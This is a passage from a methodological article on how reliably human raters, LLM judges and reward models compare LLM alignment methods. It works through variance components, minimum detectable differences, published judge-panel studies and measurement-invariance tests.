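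Suppose a human rater, an LLM judge and a reward model each compare three methods with the same baseline. The invented figures below are win rates in per cent.

| Method | Human | LLM judge | Reward model | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 38 | 45 | 43 | 42 |
| M2 | 46 | 62 | 51 | 53 |
| M3 | 54 | 52 | 59 | 55 |
| Mean | 46 | 53 | 51 | 50 |

The calculation starts with three mean squares, which measure the spread between methods, the spread between evaluators and what is left over.

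- **Methods:** the method means differ from the overall mean of 50 by −8, 3 and 5. The squares add up to 98. Multiplying by three evaluators and dividing by two degrees of freedom gives 147.
- **Evaluators:** the deviations are −4, 3 and 1, and the same calculation gives 39.
- **Interaction:** if the judge had no special preference for M2, its win rate would be 53 + 53 − 50 = 56. The actual figure is 62, which leaves 6 unexplained. The squares of all nine such remainders add up to 108, and dividing by four degrees of freedom gives 27.

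The mean square for methods is inflated by the interaction. As the Stanford AIMS Lab textbook shows for the equivalent design, its expected value is the interaction variance plus three times the method variance, three being the number of evaluators here. Solving for the components gives

σ²(m) = (147 − 27) / 3 = 40

σ²(e) = (39 − 27) / 3 = 4

σ²(me) = 27

| | One evaluator | Three evaluators |
|---|---|---|
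| Error variance, σ²(δ) | 27 | 9 |
| Eρ² | 40 / 67 = 0.60 | 40 / 49 = 0.82 |
| MDD | 14.4 points | 8.3 points |

The MDD of 8.3 points for three evaluators uses a factor of 1.96, which assumes a good estimate of the error variance, but this estimate has only four degrees of freedom. Anand advises using a quantile of the t distribution with very small samples. For four degrees of freedom, the quantile is 2.78, which raises the MDD to 11.8 points. M3's lead of 13 points over M1 still exceeds the MDD, but M2's lead of 11 points over M1 no longer does.

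M3 leads M2 by 2 points on average, but the evaluators disagree sharply. The human and the reward model each score M3 higher by 8 points, while the judge scores M2 higher by 10. Estimated separately, the standard error is 6.0 points for this comparison and 3.0 for each method's comparison with M1. The analysis pools them into a single figure of 4.2, which understates the error for M3 against M2 and overstates it for the other two comparisons.

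The coefficient of 0.82 is even less certain. An exact 95% interval based on the F distribution runs from zero to more than 0.99. The calculation also treats the three evaluators as draws from one population. With only one evaluator of each type, no analysis can distinguish a difference between people and reward models from a difference between this person and this reward model.

### What one value per cell hides

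Each win rate in the example is an average over prompts, so the estimate of 27 includes some prompt-sampling error as well as real interaction. Near a 50% win rate, the sampling variance with 100 prompts is 50 × 50 / 100 = 25. If each evaluator had scored a different set of 100 prompts, sampling error could account for almost all of the 27. With 805 prompts per evaluator, it would account for only about 3.

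Using the same prompts for every evaluator removes part of this error from the interaction but hides another part. If the sampled prompts happen to suit M3, all three evaluators will give M3 a higher win rate. The table doesn't distinguish this effect from real superiority, so σ²(mp)/n_p is included in the 40 and the MDD of 8.3 doesn't account for it.

Researchers can avoid the problem by analysing the individual scores instead of the averages. Even then, they can't separate mpe from ε if they collect only one score per combination of method, prompt and evaluator. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, has this limitation despite its 14,400 scores. Anand collected three repeats to separate the two. Leaving them mixed does no harm if future studies also use one repeat, since the error formula then divides both by n_p × n_e.

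### Detectable half the time

The name "minimum detectable difference" (MDD) is misleading, because a study has only about a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. If method B's true lead equals the MDD, random error is as likely to push the observed lead below that threshold as above it.

For the conventional 80% chance that the measured lead reaches the threshold, the true lead must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is the threshold of 1.96 plus a margin of 0.84. In the example with one evaluator, that is 20.6 points, compared with an MDD of 14.4. The MDD is therefore a reasonable test for an existing result, but anyone planning a study should use the larger figure. A lead below the MDD is also weak evidence that two methods are equal.

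### ANOVA or REML

The worked example used analysis of variance (ANOVA), which sets each mean square equal to its expected value and solves for the components. With individual scores and repeats, the formulas for the components that matter in a comparison are:

| Component | Estimate |
|---|---|
| σ²(ε) | MS(ε) |
| σ²(mpe) | [MS(mpe) − MS(ε)] / n_r |
| σ²(me) | [MS(me) − MS(mpe)] / (n_p n_r) |
| σ²(mp) | [MS(mp) − MS(mpe)] / (n_e n_r) |
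| σ²(m) | [MS(m) − MS(mp) − MS(me) + MS(mpe)] / (n_p n_e n_r) |

These formulas require complete, balanced data. The main alternative is restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which searches for the variances that best explain the scores and can work with missing cells. Messing uses it through lme4, a package for the statistical language R. For the score model above, the instruction would be:

```
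lmer(score ~ 1 + (1|method) + (1|prompt) + (1|evaluator) +
     (1|method:prompt) + (1|method:evaluator) +
     (1|prompt:evaluator) + (1|method:prompt:evaluator),
     data = scores)
```

If there are no repeats, the last interaction has to be left out of the model. With only two or three methods, it is better to enter method as a fixed effect and report the differences between methods, since so few methods provide little information about the variance between methods in general.

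REML is the natural choice when human ratings are incomplete, but it cannot fix a bad pattern of missing data. Messing notes that missing cells reduce precision and that the paper's simulations did not test unbalanced designs. Rerunning the analysis on only the prompts that every evaluator scored is a useful check.

Anand preferred ANOVA because it is fast and always gives the same answer, which mattered for a study that repeated the analysis hundreds of times. For a single final analysis, Anand considers REML better.

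ANOVA can produce negative variance estimates. If the mean square for evaluators in the example had been 20 instead of 39, σ²(e) would have been (20 − 27) / 3 = −2.3. A true variance can't be negative, so the estimate means the component is too small to measure with these data. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* follows the textbook practice of replacing such values with zero before calculating any coefficients. Anand replaces them only when reporting shares of variance and keeps the negative value when calculating error, because replacing it would raise the MDD.

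REML normally keeps variance estimates from falling below zero, and an estimate of exactly zero can be falsely reassuring. In a pilot with 30 items, Messing's analysis estimated several small components at or near zero, and the predicted error variance for rating-scale scores was 25.5% too low. An estimate of zero for σ²(me) from three judges is therefore weak evidence that judges agree about the methods. Bayesian estimation avoids the hard boundary and gives a range of plausible values, but with few evaluators that range depends heavily on the prior.

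### Bootstrap intervals

Each variance component needs a confidence interval. The parametric bootstrap simulates several hundred datasets from the fitted model, re-estimates the components in each, and takes the middle 95% of the results. This works better for variances than the usual estimate plus or minus two standard errors, because the sampling distribution of a variance estimate is skewed near zero. Anand estimated the single-judge ceiling on MT-Bench questions at 0.60, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.72.

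Intervals for average scores can also be too narrow if they treat the estimated variance components as exact. In Messing's simulations, such nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 80–90% of the time when a facet had about three levels. The parametric bootstrap raised this to 95%.

A more common bootstrap resamples only the prompts. This is fine for a claim about one fixed judge, but it leaves out the method-by-evaluator interaction. In Anand's data, resampling prompts gave a margin of 0.34–0.49 points, while the full MDD was 0.58–1.24.

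Collecting more prompts makes such intervals more misleading. In Messing's simulation, intervals that reflected only the variation between items contained the true average 42% of the time with 20 items but 7% with 2,000. The intervals narrowed, but the estimate was still off because of the particular judge, prompt wording and temperature. A comparison of methods would be less affected, because severity cancels, but the interaction would still cause the same kind of failure.

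### Linear and logistic models for binary verdicts

A win-or-loss verdict can be coded as 1 or 0 and used in the linear model above. The variance components are then on the probability scale, and the formulas for Eρ² and the MDD apply directly. A logistic model uses log-odds instead, which keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. The two models can lead to very different conclusions from the same data.

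Messing analysed a safety benchmark on which judges rated 94% of the items safe. The item-by-judge interaction made up 44% of the variance in the linear model and 87% in the logistic one. On the log-odds scale, the same percentage-point difference is much larger near 0% or 100%. Going from 94% to 99% is a change of 1.84, while going from 50% to 55% is a change of 0.20.

With pairwise verdicts, the interaction's share was about 38% in both models, but the residual's share was 40% in the linear model and 19% in the logistic one. Messing concludes that the ranking of the components does not depend on the model. For the pairwise data, this is true only if the residual is excluded, because the residual was the largest component in the linear model and the third largest in the logistic one.

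Messing considers the linear model adequate when the average rate is between 30% and 70%, which covers most comparisons against a well-matched baseline. For refusal rates or rare safety failures, the analysis should include a logistic model as a check. Percentages from the two models are not interchangeable, and variance components on the log-odds scale should not be used to calculate an MDD in win-rate points.

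One could also argue for making the logistic model the main analysis. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends generalized linear mixed models, the family that includes the logistic model, and applies them to 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST, the US standards agency that published the work, says in its summary, *New Report*, that the mixed models often gave narrower intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions. The benchmarks described in the summary measure accuracy, so the results do not show how well mixed models handle disagreement between judges.

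Ratings from 1 to 10 raise a similar question, because the step from 4 to 5 may not mean the same as the step from 8 to 9. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab textbook, the linear model is usually defensible with five or more roughly evenly spaced categories. Otherwise, it suggests a threshold model, which estimates where each evaluator draws the line between one score and the next. A judge that is strict about awarding a 10 then has a high threshold between 9 and 10, and its strictness no longer distorts the estimated quality of the outputs.

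## What measured variance components show

The most detailed measurements of how LLM judges affect scores come from two studies, Anand and Messing. Each crossed several judges with a large set of outputs, but they seem to reach opposite conclusions about pairwise scoring. Neither study compared alignment methods, so applying their figures to DPO and competing methods requires some care.

### Forty-two systems and nine judges

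Anand had nine judges score 42 systems on four sets of prompts. Each judge graded every answer three times on a 0–5 scale, using the same general rubric throughout, for a total of about 350,000 judgments. Three of the sets were random samples from public benchmarks: 42 questions from MT-Bench, 32 from AlpacaEval 2 and 17 from Arena-Hard.

The fourth set was an attempt to find more informative prompts. It began with 71 candidates that seemed likely to distinguish between systems, such as questions with a false premise or instructions with several interacting constraints. GPT-4.1, which was not on the panel, graded five systems' answers to all of them. Anand kept the 38 prompts on which the systems' scores varied most and used 30 of them in the main study, with a slightly different group of systems.

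Six of the nine judges were current models. The other three were a deliberately weak model, an older model of the kind typically used in published papers, and a duplicate of one of the six, which Anand accessed through a different provider to test whether the provider matters. Changing the provider produced only 1.4–5.0% as much disagreement about systems as changing the model.

With all nine judges, the results were:

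| Prompt set | Share of variance between systems | MDD, 30 prompts | Single-evaluator ceiling (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 4.5% | 0.63 | 0.600 (0.46–0.72) |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 4.1% | 0.58 | 0.706 (0.55–0.80) |
| Arena-Hard | 19.2% | 0.71 | 0.792 (0.69–0.86) |
| Screened prompts | 16.6% | 1.24 | 0.746 (0.65–0.81) |

The MDDs are for one judge scoring each answer once. A coefficient of 0.8 is conventionally considered reliable, and no set has a ceiling that high. Arena-Hard is close enough that Anand gives it a 41% chance of reaching 0.8, but its estimate is based on only 17 prompts.

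A system share of 4.5% sounds terrible, but much of the remaining variance comes from prompt difficulty and judge severity, which cancel when one compares systems. What matters is how the error in a comparison breaks down. For MT-Bench, Anand's figures imply the following error in one system's average score with 30 prompts and one judge:

| Source | Variance component | Contribution to error | Share of error |
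|---|---|---|---|
| System × judge | 0.029 | 0.029 | 57% |
| System × prompt | 0.286 | 0.010 | 18% |
| System × prompt × judge | 0.267 | 0.009 | 17% |
| Repeated grading | about 0.12 | 0.004 | 8% |

The system-by-judge component is by far the smallest of the four, at about 3% of the total variance in scores. But it causes more than half of the error, because it is the only one that averaging over 30 prompts doesn't reduce.

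An MDD of 0.63 is also large compared with the differences between the systems. The average MT-Bench scores of all 42 systems, from old models to the current frontier, spanned only 1.09 points, so a single judge with 30 questions can only distinguish systems that are more than half that range apart.

The screened prompts have the largest MDD in points, but their scores are also spread over a wider range (2.63 points). Relative to the standard deviation between systems in each set, the MDD is smallest for Arena-Hard (1.57), followed by the screened prompts (1.77), AlpacaEval 2 (2.31) and MT-Bench (2.67). Compared with MT-Bench, screening raised the variance between systems about tenfold, but the implied system-by-judge variance also rose about fivefold. Prompts that bring out differences between systems therefore seem to give judges more to disagree about.

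All these predictions depend on the rule that averaging k judges divides the system-by-judge variance by k. Anand tested this rule by splitting the panel into random groups of two or three judges and treating each group's average as a single judge. The disagreement between groups was 0.93 to 1.11 times what the rule predicts, with a median of 1.01.

### Which judges to count

Removing the weak judge raised the MT-Bench ceiling from 0.600 to 0.691, while removing only the older one raised it to 0.649. Keeping only the six current judges raised the ceiling on every set:

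| Prompt set | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges (95% interval) | Judges needed for 0.8, nine-judge panel | Judges needed for 0.8, six current judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 (0.68–0.87) | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 (0.71–0.90) | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 (0.86–0.95) | 2 | 1 |
| Screened prompts | 0.746 | 0.929 (0.89–0.95) | 2 | 1 |

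The judge counts assume 30 prompts and three repeats. The six-judge results, which Anand treats as the main ones, are much less alarming. One good current judge on Arena-Hard prompts distinguishes assorted systems fairly reliably.

The six-judge ceilings may still be too high for LLM judges in general, because all six judges come from two vendors. Anand repeated the exercise with five open-weight judges and found 2.17 times as much disagreement between model families as within them, after correcting for differences in how the judges used the scale. A panel from more vendors could well disagree more than these six.

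### Changing the rubric

Anand's general rubric is not the one that MT-Bench normally uses. In a second experiment, the judges scored MT-Bench answers with the benchmark's own grading prompt and 1–10 scale, and saw GPT-4's reference answers for maths, reasoning and coding. On the 38 systems, 33 questions and eight judges common to both versions, the results were:

| | General rubric | MT-Bench's own protocol |
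|---|---|---|
| Share of variance between systems | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| Single-evaluator ceiling | 0.623 | 0.798 |
| MDD on a 0–5 scale, 30 prompts | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Judges needed for 0.8 | 18 | 3 |

The ceiling happens to match the one for the six current judges, even though this panel still included the weak judge and the older one. The protocol alone therefore improved the MT-Bench ceiling about as much as dropping the three extra judges had, without adding any judgments.

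The MDD improved much less than the ceiling did. The published figures imply that the variance between systems roughly doubled, while the system-by-judge variance fell by only about a fifth. Judges disagreed nearly as much under the new protocol, but their disagreement was less harmful because the protocol spread the systems' scores about 1.4 times as far apart.

Anand changed the grading prompt, the scale and the reference answers together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The reference answers plausibly did, since a judge that can't solve a maths problem has little basis for marking it. If they were the main cause, the improvement wouldn't extend to creative writing or advice, where there is no correct answer to supply.

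### Pairwise scoring

In the pairwise experiment, Anand compared 12 of the systems with GPT-4o mini on 24 prompts. Four judges chose the better answer in every pair, twice in each presentation order. After Anand removed incomplete data, 11 systems and 19 prompts remained.

The single-evaluator ceiling was 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1.000. Some of the systems were very weak, and win rates ranged from 10% to 87%, which makes a high ceiling easier to reach. After Anand dropped the models from 2023, the ceiling was still 0.954 or 0.974, depending on the presentation order. The interval for the 0.954 figure began at 0.824, above MT-Bench's best result with pointwise scoring, 0.798.

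One judge is not enough to detect small gains in pairwise comparisons, despite what these figures suggest. With one judge, the MDD in win rate was 10.1 points for 500 prompts (the size of Arena-Hard) and 9.8 points for 805 (the size of AlpacaEval 2). The ceiling is a ratio, and it was high because the systems differed so much, with a standard deviation of about 28 points. The judges' disagreement about systems had a standard deviation of only 3.3 points, but that is large compared with the typical gain in a paper on a new method.

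The variance components suggest that the high MDD comes from the judges, whereas Anand attributes it to the difficulty of detecting a small difference in win-or-loss verdicts with a few hundred prompts. With one judge and unlimited prompts, the MDD would still be 1.96 × √(2 × 0.0011), or 9.2 points, so 805 prompts already come close to the limit. A second judge lowers the MDD to 7.1 points.

The 9.2 figure is rough because it comes from four judges and 11 systems. Using only one presentation order gives limits of 5.1 and 7.6 points for the same experiment, but a study that doesn't balance the order must also deal with position bias.

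### Disagreement about individual answers

Messing's safety experiment used 36 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of hazardous requests. Four models answered each prompt, and removing three refusals left 141 items, each a prompt paired with one model's answer. Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) labelled every item safe or unsafe eight times for each combination of five judging-prompt wordings and three temperature settings, for a total of 50,760 calls.

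The item-by-judge interaction accounted for 43.9% of the variance. About 28% was residual variation, including changes between repeats, and about 22% came from differences between items that the judges agreed on. The wording of the judging prompt contributed less than 5%. The interaction still made up 33–45% of the variance when Messing left out each judge in turn, so no single odd judge was responsible for it.

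Messing also tested whether the judges disagreed because some were more capable than others, by having three panels of three judges score the same 24 items. The interaction's share of the variance was 23.8% for the original mixed panel, 28.3% for open-weight models and 60.6% for the leading closed models. The more capable judges therefore did not agree more about which answers were safe.

The rise to 60.6% doesn't mean that disagreement itself more than doubled, because its share of the variance also grows when other components shrink. Differences between items within a hazard category fell from 49.8% of the variance with the mixed panel to 17.2% with the leading models. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Anand, who found that the ceilings rose when only current judges remained. The result also depends on a handful of borderline cases, since most of the 24 items were clearly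 safe.

In another experiment, Messing had judges assess the political ideology of 150 items, either on a Likert scale (a rating from 1 to 5) or by choosing between two responses. The shares of variance were very different:

| Source | Likert | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between items | 72.4% | 13.1% |
| Item × judge | 12.8% | 29.7% |
| Overall differences between judges | 1.7% | 20.7% |
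| Item × wording of the judging prompt | 2.8% | 3.7% |
| Residual | 9.1% | 31.4% |

Messing warns against attributing the contrast to the scoring format alone, because the two versions also required different things from the judges.

### Why the two studies seem to conflict

Pairwise scoring almost eliminated judge disagreement in Anand's study but more than doubled its share of the variance in Messing's. The results differ mainly because Anand measured disagreement about systems, while Messing measured disagreement about individual items.

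Suppose two judges compare methods A and B on ten prompts. One judge prefers B's answer on prompts 1 to 6, and the other prefers it on prompts 5 to 10. They disagree on eight prompts, which would show up as a large item-by-judge interaction. But both give B a 60% win rate, so they agree on how the methods compare overall.

In the previous section's score model, an item in Messing's safety data combines a method and a prompt. The item-by-judge interaction therefore mixes the pe, me and mpe effects. Of these, only the me effect, a judge's general preference for one method, affects the single-evaluator ceiling.

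The 43.9% could consist almost entirely of pe and mpe. Since four models answered the same 36 prompts, the data could separate the three components, but Messing's analysis does not include a system-by-judge term. Its results are a good guide for someone who needs to trust the verdict on each answer, such as a team using a judge to filter training data, but they can't show how much a difference between two methods depends on the judge.

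The same caution applies to other studies that measure items. For example, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) finds that 55.3% of the variance in pointwise scores lies between questions and counts it as signal, but differences between questions cancel when methods are compared.

The tasks also differ, since Anand's judges decided which answer was better and Messing's assessed political slant. Messing's items differed a great deal on the Likert scale and accounted for most of the variance, leaving a small share for everything else. They differed much less with pairwise choices, so the other shares had to rise.

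Messing also found some evidence that pairwise scoring helps with individual verdicts. Judges who use a rating scale differently, for instance by avoiding its extremes, can still agree on which of two answers is better. In simulations with well-behaved judges, ratings and pairwise choices recovered the true ranking about equally well. As the judges bunched their scores in the middle, only the ratings became less accurate.

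In a later experiment on 4,676 Chatbot Arena comparisons, a single judge agreed with the human voter 67.0% of the time using ratings and 68.3% using pairwise choices. Averaging over three judges and five prompt wordings raised these figures to 72.5% and 69.6%. Ratings gained much more, as one would expect if they depend more on the particular judge and wording.

No study has applied both formats to the same task and analysed both systems and items. The best explanation for now is that the studies measured different things, but nobody has tested this directly.

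### Human raters compared with LLM judges

People also disagree about systems, and in Anand's analysis of SummEval they disagreed more than LLM judges did. Three experts and five crowd workers all rated 16 systems' summaries of the same 100 articles. The table adds the single-evaluator ceiling that each variance ratio implies, 1 / (1 + ratio).

| Raters | Rater-by-system variance ÷ system variance | Implied ceiling |
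|---|---|---|
| LLM judges | 0.07–0.13 | 0.88–0.93 |
| Experts | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Crowd workers | 0.67 | 0.60 |

By Anand's calculation, two LLM judges are as reliable as three experts. Crowd workers barely distinguished between the systems at all.

This old dataset probably overstates how good the judges are, as Anand concedes, perhaps because its systems made mistakes that a modern language model can easily spot. More importantly, judges can agree with each other without being accurate. When Anand went from one LLM judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles, the generalizability coefficient rose from 0.711 to 0.959, but the rank correlation with the experts' consensus only rose from 0.596 to 0.710. The larger panel was no better at identifying the experts' top three systems. The success rate was 23–32% across all the designs, compared with 18.8% by chance.

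*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports a similar gap. Among the 27 judge variants trained for the paper, the highest correlation with human scores was far below the agreement among a group of human raters (0.474). Low variance among LLM judges may simply reflect shared preferences.

Human raters do better in studies of essay marking. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, compared two human raters with seven language models on 120 essays by 30 learners of Chinese. The human scores were more reliable overall, although the models were reasonably consistent on story-writing tasks. Both humans were trained raters for the exam, whereas the models ranged from ChatGPT-3.5 to o1. SummEval's crowd workers lacked comparable training, and Anand's nine-judge panel shows how much a few weak models can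 lower reliability. The result may therefore reflect the choice of raters and models as much as any general difference between people and machines.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 2,377 essays and found that they differed far more in severity than people do. On Brazilian exam essays, the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points out of 1,000, and severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance. Once the scores were made comparable, the models' spread in severity was 8 to 15 times that of trained human raters.

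A judge's severity cancels out of a comparison only if the judge stays the same. Sunkavalli tested five version changes, and all of them shifted severity, by as much as 133 points. A researcher who scores method A before a judge upgrade and method B after it could therefore report a gain that came entirely from the upgrade.

Unlike SummEval, both essay studies measured differences between pieces of writing rather than between the systems that produced them. The human figure that matters for alignment methods, the variance of raters' preferences between methods, therefore comes from a single old dataset. Even on individual items, people can disagree a lot when the question is subjective. In one of Messing's experiments, nine people judged which country each of 50 responses favoured. Their agreement was only 0.38 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but the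 average of all nine had a reliability of 0.85.

### From assorted systems to sibling checkpoints

It seems doubtful that judges disagree about SimPO and DPO as much as they do about GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.4 mini, so Anand's pairwise figures may not apply directly to alignment methods. If they did, many published gains would be in doubt. With Mistral-7B, for example, SimPO led DPO by 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.2 on Arena-Hard, well below the MDDs of 9.8 and 10.1 for one judge.

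Alignment papers usually compare sibling checkpoints, models that share a base model and often the same training data. They differ less in quality than 42 assorted systems do, so there is less signal to detect. The effect on reliability depends on whether the judges' disagreement shrinks as well. Suppose several sibling methods have true win rates with a standard deviation of 5 points, instead of the 28 in Anand's experiment. With one judge and unlimited prompts, the possibilities include:

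| Method-by-judge variance | Single-evaluator ceiling | MDD |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of Anand's figure | 0.96 | 2.9 points |
| One quarter | 0.90 | 4.6 points |
| The same | 0.69 | 9.2 points |
| Twice as large | 0.53 | 13.0 points |

SimPO's leads would exceed the MDD under the first two assumptions but not under the last two. The ceiling of 0.986 does not help in choosing among these assumptions. As the Stanford AIMS Lab textbook points out, a reliability coefficient is an average over a population, so a benchmark with a high coefficient can still be unreliable for the models that matter most.

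The interaction between judge and system would plausibly shrink when the systems are two checkpoints with the same base model and data. Much of judges' disagreement about assorted systems may be over house style, such as tone, formatting and willingness to refuse. The two checkpoints share much of this style, so a judge that penalizes it will mark both down equally.

Some alignment methods differ mainly in features that judges weigh differently. If one method produces longer answers than a similar method, length may account for most of the disagreement between a judge that favors longer answers and one that doesn't. The interaction between method and judge could be even larger if one method's training signal came from the judge or a closely related model, since the gain might then appear with that judge and hardly any other.

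In Anand's pairwise data, dropping the 2023 models cut the variance between systems by a third to a half, but the estimated system-by-judge variance rose in both presentation orders. This weakly suggests that judges' disagreement about systems need not shrink when the differences between systems do, though with nine systems and four judges, the increase could easily be noise.

The three prompt configurations that Anand used for each model may be a better source of evidence. They share all their weights, so they are even more closely related than two checkpoints from different training methods. Estimating how much judges disagree about configurations of the same model would give a first idea of how much they disagree about closely related checkpoints, although changing a system prompt is not the same as changing the training.

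Comparing a system with itself would not reveal a judge's bias about style, because both sets of answers have the same style and the bias affects them equally. The low false-positive rate in Anand's same-system test is therefore reassuring only about random variation in the answers. A judge with a strong bias towards long answers would pass this test and could still pick the wrong winner between a wordy method and a concise one. Comparing two training runs of the same recipe would be more informative, because the runs can differ in style, but it can't reveal a preference between recipes either.

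No published study appears to cross alignment methods, repeated training runs and all three kinds of evaluator. The method-by-evaluator variance for sibling checkpoints is therefore unknown, and any figure for it in a paper's power calculation is a guess until the researchers run their own pilot.

Training studies that do include human raters tend to use them to check the LLM judge. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three researchers rated the harmfulness of 150 responses from 11 models without knowing which model wrote each one. The judge agreed with the researchers (alpha = 0.786) almost as well as they agreed with one another (alpha = 0.807). This is good evidence that the judge can tell more harmful responses from less harmful ones, but with about 14 responses per model, agreement could have been much the same even if the judge was slightly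 too lenient towards one model.

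## Testing whether humans, LLM judges and reward models measure the same thing

Variance components measure how much evaluators disagree but not how. One judge may report only half of every real difference, while another gives one method extra points that its quality doesn't justify. Both increase the method-by-evaluator interaction, but only the extra points can change which method wins. Psychologists developed tests of measurement invariance to check whether a questionnaire works the same way in different groups of people, and the same tests can distinguish these two judges.

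### The definition and its levels

The usual definition comes from Meredith (1993). Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply it to language models that take human personality tests. If X is the score, ξ the true quality and g the group, it requires that

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where F is the distribution of scores. Among outputs of equal quality, the group must make no difference to the scores. The groups may still differ in average quality.

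Researchers usually test a simpler model, with one equation for each criterion that the evaluator scores:

score = intercept + loading × quality + error

The loading is the number of points by which the score rises when quality rises by one. The intercept sets the general level of the scores. Invariance then has three main levels:

| Level | What must match between groups | What researchers can compare |
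|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same criteria reflect the same quality | Which criteria matter, but not the size of scores |
| Metric | The loadings too | Differences between scores within each group |
| Scalar, or strong | The intercepts too | Average scores of different groups |

Equal averages don't establish any of these levels. Personality tests word some questions in reverse, so a language model that gives the same answer every time scores near the middle of the scale. Sühr and colleagues point out that human averages are often there too. A judge that gave every output a 7 could likewise match the average human rating.

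### Invariance across evaluators and across methods

If the groups are evaluators, the test shows whether people, LLM judges and reward models relate quality to scores in the same way. If the groups are alignment methods, all scored by one evaluator, it shows whether equally good outputs from methods A and B get the same expected score. Comparing the average scores of two methods requires scalar invariance across methods but not across evaluators, because a difference in evaluators' severity cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

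Suppose human raters give method A an average of 3.9 and method B an average of 3.5, and these averages reflect the true quality. Four judges score the same outputs:

| Judge | Method A | Method B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same scale as humans | 3.9 | 3.5 | +0.4 |
| One point harsher on everything | 2.9 | 2.5 | +0.4 |
| Loading of 0.5, intercept of 1 | 2.95 | 2.75 | +0.2 |
| The same, with 0.3 added to B's outputs | 2.95 | 3.05 | −0.1 |

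Only the last judge reverses the conclusion. A judge with loading λ that adds a bonus d to B's outputs measures a gap of λ × 0.4 − d. A judge with a loading of 1 could add the same 0.3 and still put A ahead by 0.1. A low loading alone doesn't change the winner, but it allows a smaller bonus to do so. It also makes the gap harder to detect. If the random error stays the same, a study needs four times as many prompts to detect a gap half as large.

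Average scores can't show which failure has occurred. A gap of 0.2 could come from a loading of 0.5, or from a loading of 1 and a bonus of 0.2 for B. Telling these apart requires outputs of varying quality from each method. The test is the same whether the bonus comes from a preference for long answers or from a link between the judge and the training data.

### Anchor outputs and factor models

The test starts with anchor outputs that every evaluator scores. The anchors should range from poor to excellent and include outputs from every method in the comparison. Outputs from a model outside the comparison would help estimate the judge's loading but couldn't reveal a bonus for B. Several people should rate each anchor, because their ratings provide the reference.

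The anchors should also use the study's own prompts and rubric. In Sunkavalli's study of essay marking, replacing five separate scores with one overall score changed judges' severity on the same essays by between −0.79 and +0.41 human standard deviations.

Each evaluator scores the anchors on several criteria, such as correctness, completeness, clarity and relevance. The researcher then fits a series of multi-group factor models:

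1. Fit the model to each group with all parameters free. If it fits badly in any group, configural invariance fails.
2. Require equal loadings. If the fit becomes clearly worse, metric invariance fails.
3. Require equal intercepts as well. If the fit becomes clearly worse, scalar invariance fails, and freeing the intercepts one at a time shows which criteria are responsible.

A common rule of thumb is that a model fits clearly worse if its comparative fit index falls by more than 0.01. The standard version of the test assumes that each group contains different outputs. When the groups are evaluators that all scored the same anchors, the researcher should instead put them in one model and let the errors for the same output correlate.

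This procedure has a serious limitation because it can only compare criteria with one another. If a judge adds 0.3 to B's clarity scores alone, clarity will differ from the pattern of the other criteria, but if it adds 0.3 to all of B's scores, the increase looks the same as better quality in the model and the test passes at every level. Only the human ratings of the anchors can reveal a uniform increase.

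### The many-facet Rasch model

Factor models treat ratings as continuous. The many-facet Rasch model is designed for ordered categories. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it as

log(P_k / P_k−1) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

P_k is the probability that evaluator j gives output n a score of k on criterion i. The log-odds of a score of k rather than k − 1 depend on the output's quality θ, the criterion's difficulty δ, the evaluator's severity α and the threshold τ for reaching a score of k.

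Differential functioning means that an evaluator is unusually severe or lenient towards one group of outputs. To test whether this happens with particular methods, the researcher subtracts a further term, β_jm, for each combination of evaluator j and method m. If β is −0.5 for a judge and method B, the odds that the judge gives an output from B the higher of two neighbouring scores are about 1.65 times what they would be if β were 0.

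The β terms need an outside reference, because without one they only measure how far each judge departs from the rest of the panel. If every judge gave B the same bonus, the bonus would be included in the estimate of B's quality. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed θ and δ at values estimated from human ratings and then estimated how the LLMs differed.

The Rasch model also assumes that all evaluators have the same loading. Its supporters regard this as a requirement of good measurement, so they treat a poor fit as evidence about the raters or the criteria, not as a reason to change the model. The graded response model instead gives each evaluator its own discrimination parameter, a, which does the work of a loading:

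P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_j(θ_n − b_jk)))

Each threshold b is the quality level at which evaluator j is as likely to give a score below k as a score of k or higher. This is the better choice for testing metric invariance across evaluators.

Researchers can also use discrimination to weight judges. *AGORA* (2026) fits a graded response model to a panel's scores and gives judges with low discrimination less weight in the combined result. This is a sensible way to limit noise, but the model estimates quality from the judges' own scores, so a judge that shares the majority's bias could receive a high weight.

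### How many anchors the test needs

A rough check is to subtract the human score from the judge's score for each anchor, then compare the methods' average differences. If these differences have a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting a 0.3-point bonus with 80% probability requires about 175 anchors per method, and detecting a 0.1-point bonus requires almost 1,600. Multi-group factor models usually need at least 100 to 200 outputs per group.

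Correcting a judge's overall severity takes far fewer human-scored examples than ruling out a method-specific bonus. With 10 human-scored essays, Sunkavalli reduced the typical error of judges' scores from 191 to 167 points on a 1,000-point scale, and 100 essays reduced it only to 160. The remaining error came largely from disagreement about particular essays, which a constant correction cannot remove.

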